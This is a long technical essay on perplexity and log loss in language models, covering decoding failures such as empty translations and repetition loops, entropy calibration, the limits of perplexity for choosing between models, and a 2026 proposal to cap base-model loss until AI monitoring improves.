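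The forecaster in this example is right about the coin, but the problem comes from asking for the single most probable run. That run minimises zero-one loss over whole runs, just as the most common waiting time minimised it for the buses.

### Empty translations and endless repetition

In the 2010s, engineers often looked for the most probable text, especially in machine translation. They used beam search, which builds several partial translations one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. This can miss the most probable translation overall. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find it. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested an English-to-German system on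 2,169 sentences. The table includes BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step (greedy) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and for almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. A small error is enough to cause this. If every token of a correct 20-token translation has a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. A model that gives stopping immediately a probability of 1 in 10,000 will then rank the empty translation first, although this mistake adds only about 0.0001 nats to its loss on the sentence.

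A larger, highly tuned system still gave the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring a minimum length mostly produced translations that were too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrected the lengths, but exact search still did slightly worse than beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems depended on search errors to work.

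Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found a related fault in open-ended writing in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to continue web pages for up to 200 tokens, and produced 5,000 passages with each of several methods. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. HUSE combines people's ratings with the model's probabilities to measure how hard it is to tell the model's text from human text, and a higher score means it is harder.

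| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.3% | – |
| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search, keeping 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% | – |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p=0.95$ | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with a far lower perplexity than human writing, but much of it repeated the same phrases over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Wider beams reduced the repetition, largely because they produced shorter passages. With a beam width of 64 or more, the model tended to stop immediately, much like the translation systems.

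Sampling from all tokens had the opposite problem. Tens of thousands of tokens each had a tiny probability, but together they came up often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling removes this tail. At each step it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities and draws one token. Unlike a fixed limit of 40 tokens, the set is small when the next word is obvious and large when many words would do. The HUSE scores are somewhat too high for the truncated methods, because the team had to mix in the full distribution at a weight of one tenth before scoring them. Without this step, both methods scored nearly zero.

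Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable than a model's most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. This may be part of the reason, but a similar gap appears in random sequences that nobody chose to be informative. If a coin is biased towards heads, the most probable run of flips is all heads, but a typical long run includes many tails.

Newer models can still give a low perplexity to bad text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making models write about a chosen subject, and used a separate 13-billion-parameter model to measure the perplexity of five sample outputs. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" over and over had the lowest perplexity, 4.29. A plain, sensible passage about carrots scored 5.15, a well-written opening to a fairy tale scored 17.47, and the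 short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31.

Five examples are weak evidence, but the team also compared average perplexity with fluency, as rated by a large language model, across 48 combinations of model and method. The rank correlation was zero. For the number of different words divided by the total number of words, the rank correlation with fluency was 0.81. Many of these methods damaged the models in ways that caused repetition, so perplexity might correlate more strongly with fluency for ordinary outputs. The result also doesn't rule out using perplexity to rank models on the same human text.

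### Entropy calibration

The two faults, loops and incoherence, correspond to text that is too probable and text that is not probable enough. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a test that detects both. Sample text from the model, average minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token it produced, and compare the result with its loss on human text. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

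$$\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim\hat p}\big[-\ln \hat p(\hat y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p^*}\big[-\ln \hat p(y)\big].$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its loss. A version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the equivalent figure for its own long outputs was 61.2.

A perfect model would pass this test, but so would some useless ones. A model that ignores context and draws each word according to its overall frequency is exactly calibrated, but it writes gibberish. The forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning has the same weakness.

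Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far entropy and loss can differ. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ nats per token of the best possible, the gap per token is at most about $\sqrt{2\epsilon(T+1)}\,\ln M$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in each document and $M$ is the vocabulary size. The proof first mixes in a little uniform noise so that no text has a probability near zero. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, an excess loss of 0.01 allows a gap of 48 nats, more than four times the largest possible entropy. To guarantee a gap below 1 nat, the loss would have to be within about 0.000004 of the best possible.

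*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests whether larger models do better in practice. It covers four families of base models, which have been trained only to predict text, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The test used 5,000 examples of each type of text.

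The models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a human-written document, but the entropy per token kept rising as they generated their own text. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter model, excerpts with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read well, though one used "the following evening" to mean six days later. Excerpts above about 5 nats were incoherent, and those below 1 nat were lists or text copied from the training data.

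Increasing model size did little to close the gap between entropy and loss on prose. In the two newer families, the gap for articles and stories was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had a gap about a quarter smaller. For code, the power was about −0.35, so the same increase in size more than halved the gap. In the two older families, the gap for prose did not shrink as models grew.

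Cao and colleagues explain this by assuming that a model goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $r$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, the chance of drawing such a token falls as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. They measured $\alpha$ at about 1.5 for code, which gives a power of −0.33. For prose it is close to 1, which gives a power close to 0, so more data barely lowers the chance because it keeps bringing in new rare words. These powers match the measured ones well, but the comparison rests on three datasets, and the developers of three of the four model families haven't published their training details.

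### What truncation gives up

Nucleus sampling and similar methods make long outputs coherent by ruling out unlikely tokens, including some that people would have used. If the model's probabilities are right and truncation removes 3% of the probability at each step, only about 5% of the 100-token passages that people write would still be possible outputs, and the other 95% would have infinite log loss.

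Lowering the temperature is gentler than truncation because it removes no tokens. It raises each token's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales, which makes likely tokens more likely. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text. The temperature that made entropy and loss equal was similar for large and small models, which may explain why people truncate large models' distributions about as much as small models'.

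They treat the loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything that people write. A reader who wants one good paragraph may not miss the lost variety, but it matters more to someone who asks a model for many attempts at a hard problem or trains other models on its output.

### What post-training changes

After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to make them more useful. This has largely removed incoherence from long outputs. Cao and colleagues found that post-training for following instructions, like truncation, lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text. After it, the largest Qwen2.5 models had too little entropy instead of too much. Llama 3 changed in the opposite direction. The team suspects this was due to a fault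 in how the software split its text into tokens.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy on their own text than on text from other models. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with about 70 billion parameters and almost absent for those with about 2 billion. The comparison did not include human text, so it isn't a direct test of calibration.

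Repetition has been more persistent. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models but a lot in open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They gave the models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30%, but the larger model it was trained to imitate looped in 4%.

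Pipis and colleagues partly explain why language models get stuck in loops by working out which predictions minimise the loss for a model of limited ability. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is correct minimises its log loss by giving each step a probability of 14% and restating the fact a probability of 30%. A program that always picks the most probable option will then restate the fact every time. Raising the temperature broke the loops, but the small models' answers were still much longer than those of the model they imitated, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They tested open models from 2025 and earlier, so we can't infer from their results how often the strongest models of late 2026 get stuck.

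Truncation and post-training both work around the next-token loss. Truncation changes how a program picks tokens, and post-training replaces the loss with another objective. Both usually increase the model's next-token loss.

Braverman and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's entropy and its loss can, in theory, be removed while also lowering the loss. The method raises the probability of each whole document to a suitable power, then rescales over all possible documents. For GPT-2, whose entropy was about 0.95 nats per token above its loss, their formula guarantees a reduction in loss of only about 0.004 nats. The true reduction could be larger, but a guarantee this small suggests why training on the loss might leave such a visible fault in place.

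Rescaling probabilities over all possible documents is infeasible. Cao and colleagues proved that one can instead adjust each token's probability according to the entropy of the text likely to follow it, provided another model can predict that entropy accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Such repairs may also have a limit. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), training with log loss can avoid the build-up of errors entirely if the model can represent the true distribution. Otherwise, no efficient algorithm can improve on log loss beyond a certain point.

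Ahmed and Singh's more practical version looks a limited number of tokens ahead and estimates the entropy for only a few candidates at each step. It beat the usual truncation methods on mathematics problems, and a language model acting as judge ranked its stories and summaries higher.

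## Choosing between language models by perplexity

Engineers mostly use perplexity to choose between models, not to judge text that a model has generated. They give each model the same human-written text and pick the one with the lowest perplexity. This requires no exam questions or graders, so it is convenient for comparing model designs, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and compressed versions of a finished model. If the models split text into tokens differently, engineers compare the loss per byte, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

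Choosing between language models by perplexity assumes that models with lower perplexity are more capable. Good evidence supports this for models trained on the same data, but in some calculations and experiments the model with higher perplexity is better.

### Mistakes that vanish in the average

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study a task with an easily defined correct answer. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and must write the same string again. At each step, the program picks the bit to which the model assigns the higher probability. The log-perplexity is the model's cross-entropy on the correct bits.

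They proved that if a model confidently copies one string at every length, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly at almost the same log-perplexity. The proof goes like this:

1. Take a string of $N$ bits that the model copies correctly, with every correct bit getting a probability safely above one half. Flip a single bit to make a new string.
2. A theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) shows that if two inputs have the same length and final symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities are almost the same for both. When $N$ is large, one flipped bit is a small enough fraction. The model therefore reads the new string and writes the old one.
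3. The copy has one wrong bit. That bit adds a limited amount to the total loss, and dividing by $N$ makes the addition as small as you like.

Suppose a model copies strings of 10,000 bits and assigns 99.9% probability to each bit it writes. Its perplexity is 1.0010 on a string it copies correctly and 1.0017 on a string where it gets one bit wrong.

The theorem covers transformers that read from left to right and encode positions in one of the usual ways. It also assumes that the model never gives a bit a probability of exactly zero. The most demanding assumption is that the model keeps copying the original string confidently, however long the string is, which no one can check for a real model. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the strings must be before a particular model fails.

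Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two models on strings of zeros and on the same strings with the last bit changed to 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, Google's general-purpose model with four billion parameters. As the strings grew, each model's output probabilities for the two strings became more alike. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of copying the changed string correctly fell sharply, and the two log-perplexities moved closer. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early.

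A very low perplexity doesn't guarantee a correct copy. But this example compares one model on two strings, while choosing a model means comparing two models on the same string. A second model that copied the changed string correctly, with the same confidence, would still have the lower perplexity on it, though the difference between 1.0017 and 1.0010 would be easy to miss in a test that also included other text. Counting wrong bits would hardly be more informative, since only 1 in 10,000 is wrong. Veličković and colleagues agree that this part of their argument is mostly about averaging. They add that averaging also weakens training, because the gradient from the failed string shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer.

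Long documents raise the same problem. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 10,000-token contract depend on a clause many pages earlier. If a model fails to use that clause and its average loss on those tokens is 5 instead of 0.1, its perplexity on the whole contract rises by only 1%. Veličković and colleagues cite work by Gelberg and colleagues in which models kept a low perplexity even when they could not access the relevant information.

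Fang and colleagues proposed a measure called LongPPL in 2025 to deal with this. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the method. A reference model scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk. LongPPL selects the tokens that are much easier to predict with the longer text, drops any that are still hard to predict, and calculates the tested model's perplexity on the rest. If the remaining tokens were the 20 tokens in the contract, LongPPL would rise from 1.1 to 148.

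The result can be erratic with so few tokens. The same paper excluded documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because they sometimes gave extremely large values. LongPPL also seems to be of little use for short text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested how well several measures predict which styles of step-by-step reasoning work well for Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

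### Accuracy and confidence

Fang and colleagues blame the averaging and not the logarithm. Veličković and colleagues think the logarithm is also at fault, and they show why with a model that answers yes-or-no questions. The model is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always gives probability $1-g$ to the answer it picks. When it is right, the correct answer had probability $1-g$, and when it is wrong, the correct answer had probability $g$. The log-perplexity is therefore

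$$L=-a\ln(1-g)-(1-a)\ln g .$$

A model with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence has an average log loss of 0.325. A model with 95% accuracy and 99.9% confidence has a loss of 0.346, so it ranks lower even though it makes half as many mistakes. Its loss on each mistake is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for the less confident model.

To find the accuracy $a'$ that a model with a different confidence $1-g'$ needs in order to draw level, set its log-perplexity equal to $L$ and solve:

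$$a'=\frac{L+\ln g'}{\ln g'-\ln(1-g')} .$$

Plotting $a'$ against confidence gives an equal-perplexity curve. These are some points on the curve for $L=0.325$:

| Confidence | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed | 92.6% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 96.5% |

As a model's confidence approaches 100%, the accuracy it needs to keep the same perplexity also approaches 100%. But a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is more confident. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a log loss of 0.551, while one with 77% accuracy and 80% confidence has a log loss of 0.542, and so a lower perplexity.

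We consider this only partly a defect, because log loss is a proper scoring rule for probabilities and the 95% accurate model's probabilities are bad. Its confidence implies one error in 1,000 questions, but it makes one in 20. Someone who acts on the probabilities may be right to prefer the other model, while someone who only reads the answers should prefer the more accurate one. Recalibrating the more accurate model to 95% confidence would remove the conflict in this example by lowering its log-perplexity to 0.199. Real models are more complicated because their confidence varies between questions.

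To see how often such reversals happen in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on the parity task, which is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and measured the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy across the checkpoints. On new strings of the same lengths it was −0.94, so choosing by perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

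This probably happened because the model became more confident as it mastered short strings, and stayed confident on long strings where it was often wrong. The team measured perplexity on the long strings themselves, so testing on unfamiliar inputs does not prevent the problem. Still, the result comes from one small model on a task where transformers are known to generalise badly. If accuracy on the long strings was close to chance, some of the differences between checkpoints may be luck.

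### Models trained on the same data

The best evidence for perplexity comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each one's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The checkpoints from a training run fall along a smooth curve. The team then changed one feature of training at a time to see whether the curve moved.

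Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, even when the comparison was between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once, the learning rate or its schedule made almost no difference. The table shows six models with about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training.

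| Training data | Model | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Models trained on the same data have similar scores in both columns. Ranking models by how well they predict ordinary text fails across datasets, because the models trained on the Pile predict it best but do much worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

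This result is a bit weaker than its common summary, "equal loss means equal ability". With FineWeb-Edu, Llama had the lower loss on ordinary text but the higher loss on answers, so small differences in perplexity can still mislead. Ability here also means the loss on the correct answer, not the share of questions the model gets right. One Mamba model followed the curve closely on a hard science test but never did better than guessing. Some models from another group did not fit the curve despite using the same data, possibly because they used the same weights to read and predict tokens.

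In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of data and measured their accuracy on 12 benchmarks. S-shaped curves relating accuracy to loss or similar measures generally fit with an $R^2$ above 0.95. But the models differed enormously in size and training, so the close fit doesn't show that perplexity can distinguish between two models of similar quality. Predicting larger models' accuracy directly from the amount of computation gave an average error of 2%, compared with more than 6% for predicting the loss first and then the accuracy.

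In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to compare model designs with the data held fixed. They found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They had to try 256 combinations of settings at each model size before the loss followed an accurate trend, and with only four combinations they saw no trend. A design can therefore lose a comparison because it was poorly tuned.

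*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reports more pessimistic results. It re-examined 46 tasks from a well-known study, and performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss fell.

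The 39% is the share of tasks on which a simple formula fits well, not the share on which the model with lower perplexity performs better. On a task where performance jumps suddenly, the model with lower loss may still perform better. Some irregularities also came from the experiment. Performance on one set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but it did in a group with a wider range of losses.

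Their more worrying finding for anyone choosing training data is that which dataset looks better can depend on the text used to measure perplexity. They compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a task of answering questions in a conversation. At the same perplexity on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better at the task, but at the same perplexity on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do better.

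### Memory-saving training and compression

With some training methods, perplexity doesn't reliably predict task performance, even when models are trained on the same data. Low-rank pretraining saves memory by restricting a model's weights, or the updates to them, to a smaller number of independent directions. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained models on C4 with five low-rank methods and with ordinary full-rank training. Here are the results for the largest models, which had 350 million parameters. We calculated the averages over all 11 tasks from the separate scores.

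| Method | Perplexity | Average of 11 tasks | Reading comprehension | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fira | **17.4** | 42.8 | 47.0 | 76.2 |
| Full-rank | 19.4 | 42.0 | 45.4 | **79.5** |
| CoLA | 19.6 | **43.4** | **55.5** | 78.2 |
| GaLore | 19.9 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 77.1 |
| SLTrain | 20.6 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 78.7 |
| ReLoRA | 30.0 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 76.6 |

Fira had the lowest perplexity of the six methods by a clear margin, but the worst grammar score. CoLA had slightly higher perplexity than full-rank training but scored 10 points higher on reading comprehension. Both score gaps are far larger than the sampling error from the test questions, but the gap between CoLA and Fira in the overall average is not. Each method also had only one training run, so another run might change the order.

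Perplexity identified ReLoRA as the weakest method overall but was poor at choosing among the decent models. Across 90 checkpoints of different sizes and stages of training, it predicted average performance with a correlation of about 0.87. Adding eight measurements of the models' weights and internal activity raised this to about 0.9.

Results for compressed models are similar. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on financial tasks after compression by each of six methods. Four of the methods use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and the other two, SparseGPT and Wanda, use pruning, which deletes weights.

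| Version | Perplexity on WikiText | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranks the six compressed versions in the right order for classification. For numerical questions, it ranks GPTQ second, but GPTQ was fourth. GPTQ may have had an unfair advantage because it adjusts the weights using a sample of text, and that sample came from WikiText, which Ye and colleagues also used to measure perplexity. AWQ used WikiText too, but only to set scaling factors.

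A single perplexity score also can't show which of a model's abilities compression has weakened. Pruning with Wanda lowered the model's score by 19 points on classification and 41 on numerical questions. Ye and colleagues advise comparing the compressed model with the original on examples of the actual task.

### Which model to train further

Base models usually go on to post-training, so a team choosing between them wants to know which will be best afterwards. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) argues that a model's performance after post-training depends on whether the base model gives good answers enough probability to produce them in a reasonable number of attempts. The paper mostly studies best-of-$N$ sampling, where the model writes $N$ answers and a grader keeps the best one.

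Suppose each problem in a test set has one correct answer, which is 1,000 tokens long. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1 on nine out of ten problems and $e^{-100}$ on the rest.

| | Loss per answer | Loss per token | Solved in 100 attempts | Solved in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **6.9** | **0.007** | 9.5% | **Almost 100%** |
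| Model B | 10.0 | 0.010 | **90%** | 90% |

Model A has the lower cross-entropy, but model B is far better for anyone who can make only 100 attempts at a problem. Cross-entropy is an average, so the problems B has almost no chance of solving raise B's average a lot, even though 100 attempts will almost certainly fail whether a problem would take a million attempts or $e^{100}$.

The coverage profile counts the hopeless cases instead. If $\pi$ is the distribution of answers in the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the model's, then

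$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of answers to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low, so a lower value is better. For $N=100$, it is 100% for model A and 10% for model B. For $N=10{,}000$, it is 0% for model A and 10% for model B. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed.

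Low cross-entropy guarantees good coverage in principle. If $D$ is the amount by which the loss on a whole answer exceeds the best possible, then $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le D/(\ln N-1)$. But $D$ tends to grow with the length of the answer. If the excess is 0.01 per token and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, $D$ is 10, and the number of attempts $N$ would have to be about $e^{101}$ to bring the bound down to 10%.

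Next-token training improves coverage much faster than this bound suggests. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and never appears in a small training set. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the expected log loss infinite, but the model still covers 99.9% of cases. In experiments on a graph puzzle, $D$ rose in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage at the end of training was about the same for every length. Within a training run, $D$ kept falling even when coverage got worse. $D$ and coverage predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

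Coverage is harder to use than perplexity, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real text. Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints through a tournament that compares them in pairs. On the puzzle, this method found better checkpoints than choosing the lowest $D$ did. Their theory assumes that the model family can represent the training data exactly and that good answers are reasonably common in the data. How far coverage determines success is less well understood for reinforcement learning than for best-of-$N$ sampling.

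In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale. They rewarded four models for producing a particular film quote, and varied how likely each model was to produce it at the start. They raised that probability in one version of each model by training it on examples that included the quote.

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | With examples, before | With examples, after |
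|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

In its original form, the largest model never produced the quote, so it received no reward and learned nothing. (The paper's text also describes Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, but its table gives the 10% shown here.) The experiment supports the idea that the starting probability of a good answer matters. It doesn't test whether coverage predicts success better than cross-entropy, because Clay and colleagues didn't compare the models' perplexities.

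A more detailed reward can make up for a low starting probability. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quote nearly 50% of the time when it received credit for getting close. The team also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one competition mathematics problem. The model initially solved it in about 4% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%, and giving credit for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with negligible probability in the base model, but the starting rates of 0.5% and 4% are not negligible. When they first reduced the probability of the correct answer to the mathematics problem to almost 0%, the model learned some of the intermediate steps but never solved the problem.

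## The 2026 proposal to limit AI development by perplexity

If post-training mostly strengthens abilities that a base model already has to some degree, a limit on base models would also limit the finished systems. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and called for common limits on base models. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and developers would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit.

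### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on code from its own internal codebase. The code has never been public, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff calling this code their best held-out test and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's codebase. Pachocki links these values to abilities:

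| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

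The middle column is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the log-perplexity in nats. Small differences in this column compound over a long text. For 1,000 tokens of code, a fall in $L$ from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the whole text about $10^{100}$ times as probable.

Most of the recent fall in log-perplexity happened quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

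The faster rate may not last. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the improvements then arrived together. The graph may also be misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the graph's shape.

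### The case for limiting loss

Pachocki argues that a limit should apply to pretraining because the surprises come mainly from that stage. Pretraining creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and developers then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring those abilities out. Developers can also keep measuring next-token loss after benchmarks of particular skills go out of date. Models had largely solved the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4.

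The proposal also responds to the prospect of AI improving AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up. The proposed standard would therefore name a first limit and a concrete achievement that developers must reach before passing it. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

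A loss limit has one clear advantage over the training-computation thresholds that regulators already use, because it would apply to a model however little computation went into it. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described $10^{26}$ operations as a starting point for regulation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Better algorithms made this possible. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June, but further improvements could make that number obsolete too.

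Pachocki lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test data and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also leaves out progress after pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because code is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model.

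Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much progress a given limit would prevent. If the floor were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same drop would remove 55%. Pachocki expects smaller falls in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, lowering the limit by a fixed amount would allow a larger gain in ability when the limit is closer to the floor.

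### Comparing one laboratory with another

Microsoft soon reported that its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because, according to Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the test set and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Most other developers don't have this permission and split text differently.

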